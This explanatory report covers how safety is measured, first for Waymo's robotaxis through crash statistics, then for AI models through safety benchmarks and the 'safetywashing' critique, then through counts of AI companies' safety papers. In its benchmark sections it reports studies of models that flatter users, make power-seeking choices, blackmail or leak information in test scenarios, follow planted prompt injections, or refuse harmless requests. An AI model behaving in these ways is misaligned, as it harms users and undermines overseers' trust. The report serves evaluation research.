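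Another problem, Koopman told Zipper, is that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car, so there is no occupant to injure. IIHS found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in crashes were also empty. Four-fifths of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the occupied cars' crashes. The best reply is to look at outcomes that don't depend on passengers. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down by 93%.

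Even so, human drivers as a group are an easy standard, because they include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, came closer to the comparison with new conventional cars that Koopman has asked for. Waymo reports that in 25 million miles of driving, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the gap. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is much harder to produce, because nobody has a good count of the miles they drive.

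Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company should disclose how much remote staff help its cars. Waymo replied that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance consistent with industry practice. The help does little to undermine the crash rate, which measures the cars and the remote staff together, but the result might not hold if Waymo assigned more cars to each member of staff.

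Software updates are a more serious problem. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major one, since the new version may be worse than the old. Waymo says it tests each update before release and that dividing its miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. That answer was stronger when Waymo had driven only 7 million miles. It now drives about 17 million miles a month, which at its injury rate would produce 11 or 12 injury crashes. Outsiders can subtract one quarter's cumulative figures from the next quarter's to see whether the recent rate is getting worse, though a moderate change would take a few months to show.

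Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a sign or a light. Waymo wrote the crash descriptions, so they may be biased in its favor, but its overall figures are some help. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected from the human baseline. That reduction is smaller than the one for crashes at junctions, where there were 15 instead of 404, but it is hard to reconcile with the common complaint that driverless cars brake oddly and cause other people to hit them.

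Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on comparable city streets, but it does not extend to freeways, snow or other companies' cars. Zipper found independent researchers unconvinced in January 2026, six months before the IIHS study appeared.

### Why deaths take longer to judge

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death before anyone could be confident they were at least as safe as human drivers.

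If human drivers have r deaths per mile, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of no deaths in m miles at the same rate as e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the cars' rate is no higher than r, this chance has to be 5% or less:

e^(−rm) ≤ 0.05, so rm ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, so m ≥ 3/r

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. They estimated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers by a specific margin takes far more driving, which they put at "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles".

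Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach the 275 million, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles or so and reported that the company was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). Another vehicle hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove away.

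A third death occurred in August 2026, when an SUV hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison does not cover August 2026 or Dallas.

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes. The result, one crash per 63.5 million miles, is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But this compares one fleet's fatal crashes with deaths among all drivers, the flaw described earlier. In the IIHS data, which allow a closer comparison, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate,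 they would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two. Two crashes are too few for either calculation to be convincing.

The human baseline predicts about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Waymo does not report deaths separately, but its figures imply only three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which it had not yet obtained a police report. Each fatal crash increases the distance a company needs to drive, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, the distance is about 286 million miles with two fatal crashes and 352 million with three. If there were only two, Waymo was just short of showing that its cars are no more likely than human-driven ones to be in a fatal crash. But the IIHS baseline covers different years and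 a different mix of neighbourhoods, and a modest change to it would reverse that result.

This table compares the four outcomes. The crash counts for the first three are back-calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the fatal row assumes two crashes and the IIHS baseline. The intervals allow for error in both directions, so they are a little wider than the test above would give.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | 95% interval for the difference |
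|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Death | 2 | 6 | 96% fewer to 21% more |

The serious-injury result in the third row gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, the subject of the fourth, since most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths. Waymo also reports that in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, however, and deaths might not fall as much as injuries. Liu suspects, for example, that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts. In the IIHS sample, five of the 33 occupied Waymos had someone unbelted.

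Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will need around 2 billion miles. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), which implies about 17 million a month that spring. At that pace, reaching 2 billion would take more than eight years, though the fleet is growing. Until then, the claim that Waymo's cars are already saving lives is a reasonable forecast from the injury data, but the data on deaths can't confirm it.

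### What an average hides

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

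The freeway incidents would not have changed the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it says it has too few miles for a useful result. Waymo also said that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and a crash rate omits near misses on any kind of road. It also omits Waymo's failures to stop for school buses when no one is hit, though a car that keeps passing stopped buses may eventually meet a child stepping out in front of it. Waymo issued a recall over these failures in December 2025, but a month later another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists that case as open.

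Waymo's comparison also omits some actual crashes, because it includes only those in which something touches the Waymo. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes the crash. The rule has a fair basis, since police records don't list untouched vehicles in human crashes either. But it favours driverless cars if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do, and Understanding AI found that stopping in the wrong place, or for too long, accounted for most of Waymo's possible mistakes.

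Driverless cars also share software, so they can all fail in the same way at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. The mistakes of millions of human drivers are unrelated, so last year's human crash rate is a good guide to next year's. A fleet's record predicts its future less reliably if one update can change every car overnight.

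Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that people will look at each bad crash and ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, rather than judge by averages. His main example is the 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath. Koopman finds five things it should have done better. An inattentive person might have made some of the same mistakes, but no reasonable driver would have forgotten the pedestrian under the car.

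It seems right that an injury caused by a distracted human driver matters just as much, and that rejecting a safer technology because its failures look strange would leave more people injured. But strange failures also matter when interpreting the crash rate, because they reveal situations that the developer had not anticipated and that might be too rare to have affected the average so far.

Sometimes it isn't clear what a human driver would have done. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica after braking from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to the company's model, an attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. But it was drop-off time and the car was 40 feet from a 15-mile-per-hour zone, so a careful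 driver might have been going more slowly to begin with.

A rate per mile also doesn't account for the number of miles driven, so total injuries could rise even as the rate falls if robotaxis lead people to travel more. Waymo answers that it would have to increase all driving by over 80% to cancel out its benefit, which understates its case. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replace. Empty trips between passengers add far less driving than that. This argument doesn't cover passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, since their trips replace no human driving.

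### Weaker measures

Before driverless cars had covered enough miles to estimate crash rates, many people compared companies by their disengagement reports. California has for years required companies testing automated cars to disclose how often the automation failed or the test driver had to take over. A company could then advertise how many miles its cars drove between disengagements.

The disengagement rate is a poor measure of safety. A company's figure gets worse if its test drivers take over early out of caution, and improves if they wait or if the company tests on easy roads. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and there is no human baseline because people don't disengage from their own driving. Disengagement reports are more useful for learning what confuses the software. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars disengage or crash are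 routine for humans.

Tesla's comparisons do concern crashes, but they fail nearly every step of the method. Its safety reports have long compared the miles driven between crashes on Autopilot to a US average. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile, while the average covers all roads and cars of every age. Tesla has also counted crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, while the US figure has included any crash reported to the police. Human drivers have about 1.06 crashes per million miles that set off their own airbags, according to Waymo, and 4.06 that are reported to the police, according to IIHS, so this kind of mismatch alone can make the same drivers look almost four times safer.

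Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is even harder to assess. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it redacts almost everything important in its reports to NHTSA, including the description of what happened, so outsiders can't review its crash descriptions as IIHS did Waymo's. An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis "to draw any conclusions." Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting a whole description and to make them report their miles by month and place. Both changes would take little effort, since companies already have the information.

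## Telling safety scores apart from general ability in AI models

Cars can be compared by crashes per mile driven, but nobody publishes a count of the harm a general-purpose AI model does per conversation. Companies instead cite scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", with better scores than three other Claude models.

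A score like this can rise because a company has made its model safer, or because it has trained a more able model, which does better on almost any test, including some meant to measure safety. Customers would have paid for the extra ability anyway, so presenting it as safety work would be safetywashing. In 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed a way to tell safety improvements apart from gains in general ability.

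### Measuring how closely safety follows ability

Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models that anyone could download. They collected each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with a wide spread of scores would not count for more than the others.

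They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. One of the researchers explained that principal component analysis gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but suspected that a plain average would lead to similar conclusions. The researcher was replying to a reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post about the study.

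Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, flipping the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

An invented example with six models and two ability tests is small enough to work by hand. The numbers in brackets are ranks, from lowest to highest.

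| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Ability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.69 (1) | 30 (1) | 62 (4) |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.60 (2) | 42 (3) | 48 (2) |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.53 (3) | 38 (2) | 80 (6) |
| D | 70 | 50 | 0.53 (4) | 55 (4) | 41 (1) |
| E | 80 | 60 | 1.28 (5) | 71 (6) | 55 (3) |
| F | 90 | 70 | 2.02 (6) | 66 (5) | 70 (5) |

The knowledge scores have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 17.1, and the maths scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 21.6. Model F scored 90 in knowledge, which standardises to (90 − 65) / 17.1 = 1.46, and 70 in maths, which standardises to (70 − 40) / 21.6 = 1.39. Principal component analysis always gives two positively correlated, standardised columns equal weights of 1/√2, or about 0.71. F's ability score is therefore 0.71 × (1.46 + 1.39) = 2.02.

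When no models are tied, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For truthfulness, the differences are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89, or 89%. Jailbreak resistance is how well a model holds out against prompts written to trick it into breaking its rules. Here the squares add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/210 = 0.09, or 9%. A company that replaced model C with model E could advertise a rise in truthfulness from 38 to 71 without having done any work on truthfulness. It would have nothing to advertise on jailbreak resistance, which would fall from 80 to 55.

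Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The cutoff also makes statistical sense, because two unrelated rankings of 26 models will, by chance, have a correlation between about −39% and 39% in 95% of cases.

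The researchers repeated the calculation using training compute, the amount of computation used to train each model, instead of the capabilities score. They had enough information to do this for 21 of the 26 models. The correlations were mostly similar, which is reassuring because training compute doesn't depend on the choice of ability benchmarks.

### What the test found in 2024

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to follow general ability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

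| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right and wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
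| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that would help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

GPQA seems a poor fit for a list of safety benchmarks because a model's score mainly shows how well it can do science. Its creators hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. That is a real safety problem, but researchers now routinely use GPQA to measure general ability.

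More able models were better at recognising wrongdoing on the ETHICS benchmark, but made worse choices on the MACHIAVELLI benchmark and flattered users more. A company worried that a powerful model might pursue harmful aims should care mainly about how its models behave, so a high ETHICS score would do little to support its safety rationale.

Developers sometimes cite the wrong tests as evidence of safety. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has one set of questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The text does answer the second set, so a model can do well by reading carefully. The correlation between scores and general ability was −37.3% for the first set and 76.8% for the second. BBQ's creators presented the second set as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting it as a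 safety result.

The signs of the correlations are more reliable than the exact percentages. With 26 models, a correlation of −49.9% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −74% to −14%. Even that range assumes the models are independent, and eight of them were versions of Qwen-1.5, from a single developer. The main analysis also left out closed models, including all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, partly because some tests need the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which is hard to obtain for closed models. In a separate calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o was clearly more able than any of the 26, so the sample did not include the most capable models even in 2024.

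### When the formula decides the answer

A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, which helps users know when to double-check its answers. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They correlated each measure with the models' accuracy on the exam, rather than with the capabilities score. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. An outsider using the Brier score would conclude that calibration was nearly the same as accuracy, while one using RMS calibration error would conclude that the two were nearly unrelated.

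The reason is that the Brier score mixes two things. For answers that are either right or wrong,

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the share of answers at a given level of confidence that are right. Suppose that one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an RMS error of zero. But the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second has 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and lower is better. A company could cut its Brier score by more than half and report better calibration when its model had only become more accurate.

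RMS error also correlated with accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The correlation was 47.9%, above the study's cutoff.

TruthfulQA has a similar problem when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Its correlation with general ability was 32.8% when any answer that wasn't false counted as truthful, including "I have no comment", and 72.9% when the score also considered whether answers were informative. Current measures of hallucination have the same problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and reports the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. In mid-2026 the lowest rate on its list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost always declined when it didn't know. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, larger models knew more but did not consistently have lower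 hallucination rates. The measure is therefore fairly distinct from ability, but a company could still improve its score by making a model decline more often.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an even stranger case among tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran four safety benchmarks with the official code on up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers:

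- R-Judge shows a model 571 records of agents at work and asks whether each is safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, to see whether it follows them.
- AgentDojo does much the same in a simulated workplace, though only five models completed it.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks.

They also measured each model's general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA. Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

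R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the set, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all of them, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702.

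F1 also had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless records a model correctly clears, had a correlation of 0.16. The choice of formula therefore affects how closely scores for the same answers track general ability. Specificity alone is not enough, because a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, gives a program that always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe" 0.5, the same as guessing.

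### When the choice of models decides it

Wang and colleagues at first thought they had found a trade-off between avoiding harmful tasks and avoiding false alarms about harmless ones. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but +0.02 among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as two unrelated rankings would produce. The larger sample doesn't settle the matter, since leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. But a company that had stopped at seven models could have published a persuasive and probably false explanation of why its agent was overcautious.

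The correlation with ability was just as unstable. Specificity's correlation with MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models tested but fell to 0.16 among 20.

A reader of the *Bitter Lesson* post had raised this problem in 2024, noting that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capabilities by including more models with heavy safety training. The reader also suggested that newer models might be safer because they had received more safety work, and more capable for unrelated reasons. A researcher replied that the correlations do depend on the chosen models and ability benchmarks and do not show causation, but defended them as a practical starting point.

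The second objection has become stronger. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular settings) from a July 2026 leaderboard. A single component still explained 79.4% of the variation in their scores, but release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main ability factor. So if companies improve their safety training every year, safety scores will rise along with ability even if ability does nothing to raise them. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would reduce this problem.

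Pooling different groups can also produce a correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Across all 100 combinations, better language ability went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. A model that was unusually good at a language by its own standards was no harder to attack in that language.

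Other recent tests have found little connection between safety and ability. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents will misuse dangerous capabilities, the correlation between safety and general ability was about 0.10. *PropensityBench* measured ability with a rating based on users' votes, taken from a later version of a leaderboard that Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. These benchmarks measure different things from the 2024 ones, so they don't show that the old correlations have disappeared, but they are a reason not to assume that the 2024 percentages hold for today's models.

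### What a correlation can't settle

A safety property that improves with general ability may still be real. If a more able model misreads fewer instructions, it will delete fewer files by accident, which benefits users whether or not a safety team was responsible. But a high correlation between safety scores and general ability undermines the company's claim to credit for the improvement. Ren and colleagues use the term "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that raise a model's safety disproportionately compared with its other qualities. A company that justifies its research by the safety it will produce needs to show this kind of progress.

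A high correlation can even be a sign that safety research has worked. Some of the 2024 tests compared chat models with base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. Among base models, refusing plainly harmful requests had a correlation of −65.5% with ability, since the more able ones were more likely to comply. Among chat models, it was −18.2%, probably because developers had trained many of them to refuse. If the whole industry then adopted a method that worked better on more able models, the correlation would turn positive, and the test would flag the benchmark as a likely tool for safetywashing even though safety had improved. Ren and colleagues hope for such methods and recommend that safety researchers move on to other problems once such methods exist. That is sensible advice about what to study next, but the correlation remains a poor guide to who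 deserves credit for past improvements.

A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed nine of the 2024 benchmarks with low or negative correlations and found that many had little correlation with one another, except for three jailbreak tests. The benchmarks may measure separate kinds of safety, or some of them may measure very little.

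A larger study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute provides better evidence for separate kinds of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests did worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A company could therefore improve its refusal scores by making a model refuse more requests, whether harmful or harmless.

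A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives a model credit whenever it fails to complete a harmful task, whether it refused or was unable to do it. The model that scored safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, which had one of the lowest GPQA scores and recognized only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless.

Wang and colleagues' most useful result for judging companies may be that models of similar ability differ widely in safety. The researchers put models in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information. Among the more able models, safety scores ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, and part of the difference was associated with which developer made the model. The researchers don't claim that developers' choices caused this, because they tested few models from each developer and MMLU and GPQA don't measure every ability.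 But if safety came automatically with ability, the range should have been much narrower.

We may learn little about harm even from a well-built benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks that people already understood, 79% relied on pass or fail rates, and 68% used single exchanges rather than longer conversations. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their cutoffs.

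One of their ten recommendations would bring benchmark scores closer to a crash rate:

unsafe answers per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content made up 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about 1 unsafe answer about self-harm per 100,000 queries and about 900 about sexual content. (The paper's own table gives about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) The estimate assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts, treats every unsafe answer as equally bad, and has no human baseline. Still, it shows that two refusal rates that both seem good can lead to very different numbers of unsafe answers in practice.

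A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In the researchers' test of responses to American teenagers who had attempted suicide, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT.

More able models can also do more damage when they fail. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned by a significant margin but added that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary that quotes the card. Later in 2026, in its report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made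 it less certain.

### What a company would have to report

To credit a company's safety research with an improvement, an outsider needs to know how the model would have scored without that research. Comparing a new model with last year's can't show this, because nearly everything else has changed.

The company could instead train two copies of the same model, one with the safety method and one without, and test both for safety and general ability. Suppose last year's model scored 45 for jailbreak resistance, and this year's scores 50 without the new method and 70 with it. If both of this year's copies are equally able, the company could truthfully advertise a gain of 25 points, but only 20 would come from the method. If the safer copy were much less able, an outsider would want to know whether it was resisting jailbreaks or had just become worse at following instructions. The company would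 also need to state whether it developed the method itself or took it from published work.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed specifically at safety reduced vulnerability by much more than greater ability alone would predict.

Anthropic already publishes part of such a comparison. It tested whether a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, could run an online influence campaign. That version fell well short of running one by itself, while the fully trained model refused to try. The results distinguish the model's ability from its refusals, but they don't show how much each part of the safety training contributed.

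An outsider would need several other things from the company:

- The capabilities correlation of each safety benchmark it cites, with a list of the models behind the figure, so that critics can add or remove some and recalculate it.
- Both kinds of error, meaning harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused, along with the score that a program giving the same response every time would get.
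- Which part of the product earned the score. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores because filters blocked the test prompts before they reached the model. Filters are legitimate safety work, but their success is not evidence that the model itself is aligned.
- The model's answers to individual questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave more cautiously on only part of a test and caught at least 80% of these cases from the unusual pattern of answers, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. A total score would hide such patterns.
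- How much the scores vary when the company repeats the test, and which scores got worse.

Bad results are some of the most useful, because a company has little reason to invent them. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview in behavioural tests. That is also modest evidence that these scores don't simply rise with every release. But Anthropic designs and runs its own behavioural audit, and outsiders can't calculate the audit's capabilities correlation without results for many models, including other companies'.

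## Counting an AI company's safety papers, computing power and staff

Benchmark scores are evidence about a company's models, but an outsider may also want to know how much of the company's effort goes into making those models safe. Papers are the easiest part of that effort to count because companies publish them. Computing power and staff are closer to what the company spends, but outsiders mostly learn about them from promises, leaks and estimates.

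### How a publication count works

The analyst collects what a company published over some period, sorts each item by topic and divides the number of safety items by the total. Each step involves a choice that can change the resulting share.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, skipped the division. It collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, keeping only those about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It found 80 and sorted them into nine approaches. This can't show what share of a company's research concerns safety, but it does show which problems the companies were neglecting. Three kinds of work had few papers or none, and the institute did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to do them:

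- deliberately training misaligned models in order to study them;
- studying the risks that arise when several AI systems interact;
- designing systems to be safe from the start.

A count like this is most useful when an outsider compares it with a company's own plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that the company would test its safety methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods caught them. A year later, this kind of testing was one of the three neglected areas. OpenAI may have done the work without publishing it, but an outsider would know to ask about it.

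For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered a much larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft). With help from o3-mini, an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. For much of the analysis, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

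Strauss and colleagues found that companies were increasingly concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release, and were losing interest in biased outputs. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. They think commercial incentives are part of the reason, since a company gains little by publicising the harm its own products do. But the figure was only 6% for universities, which have no chatbots to protect. The paper notes that university researchers lack data on how people use the models, but companies have that data, which makes their 4% harder to excuse.

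Some of the missing work probably exists in other forms. Companies revise their models in response to user feedback without writing papers about it, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the testing reports that companies publish with new models.

Even the overall share of company papers that are about safety is uncertain. The paper lists 383 safety papers from companies and 2,157 company papers in all, which gives 18%. But its totals for companies and universities add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 less than its headline figure of 9,439, and 1,178 is also the total number of safety papers. If the listed totals leave out safety papers, the companies' share is 15%. If the headline figure counts safety papers twice, 18% is right. Either way, the companies' share is higher than the universities' share, which is 12% or 13%.

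### How the definition changes the answer

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) measured the whole research field rather than companies. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, by title and abstract, into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, which works out to about 35 papers in 2020 and about 1,300 in 2025.

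This gives a rough standard for judging a company's trend. A company whose safety share rose over those years may only have been keeping up with the field. Some of the rise may also come from researchers describing similar work in more fashionable terms, and a classifier that reads only abstracts would struggle to detect this.

Silva calls the definitions the study's main design decision and criticizes what the usual definition of safety leaves out. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

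The table shows how the three counts would probably treat some invented papers.

| Invented paper | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Strauss and colleagues | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon | Safety | Safety | Safety |
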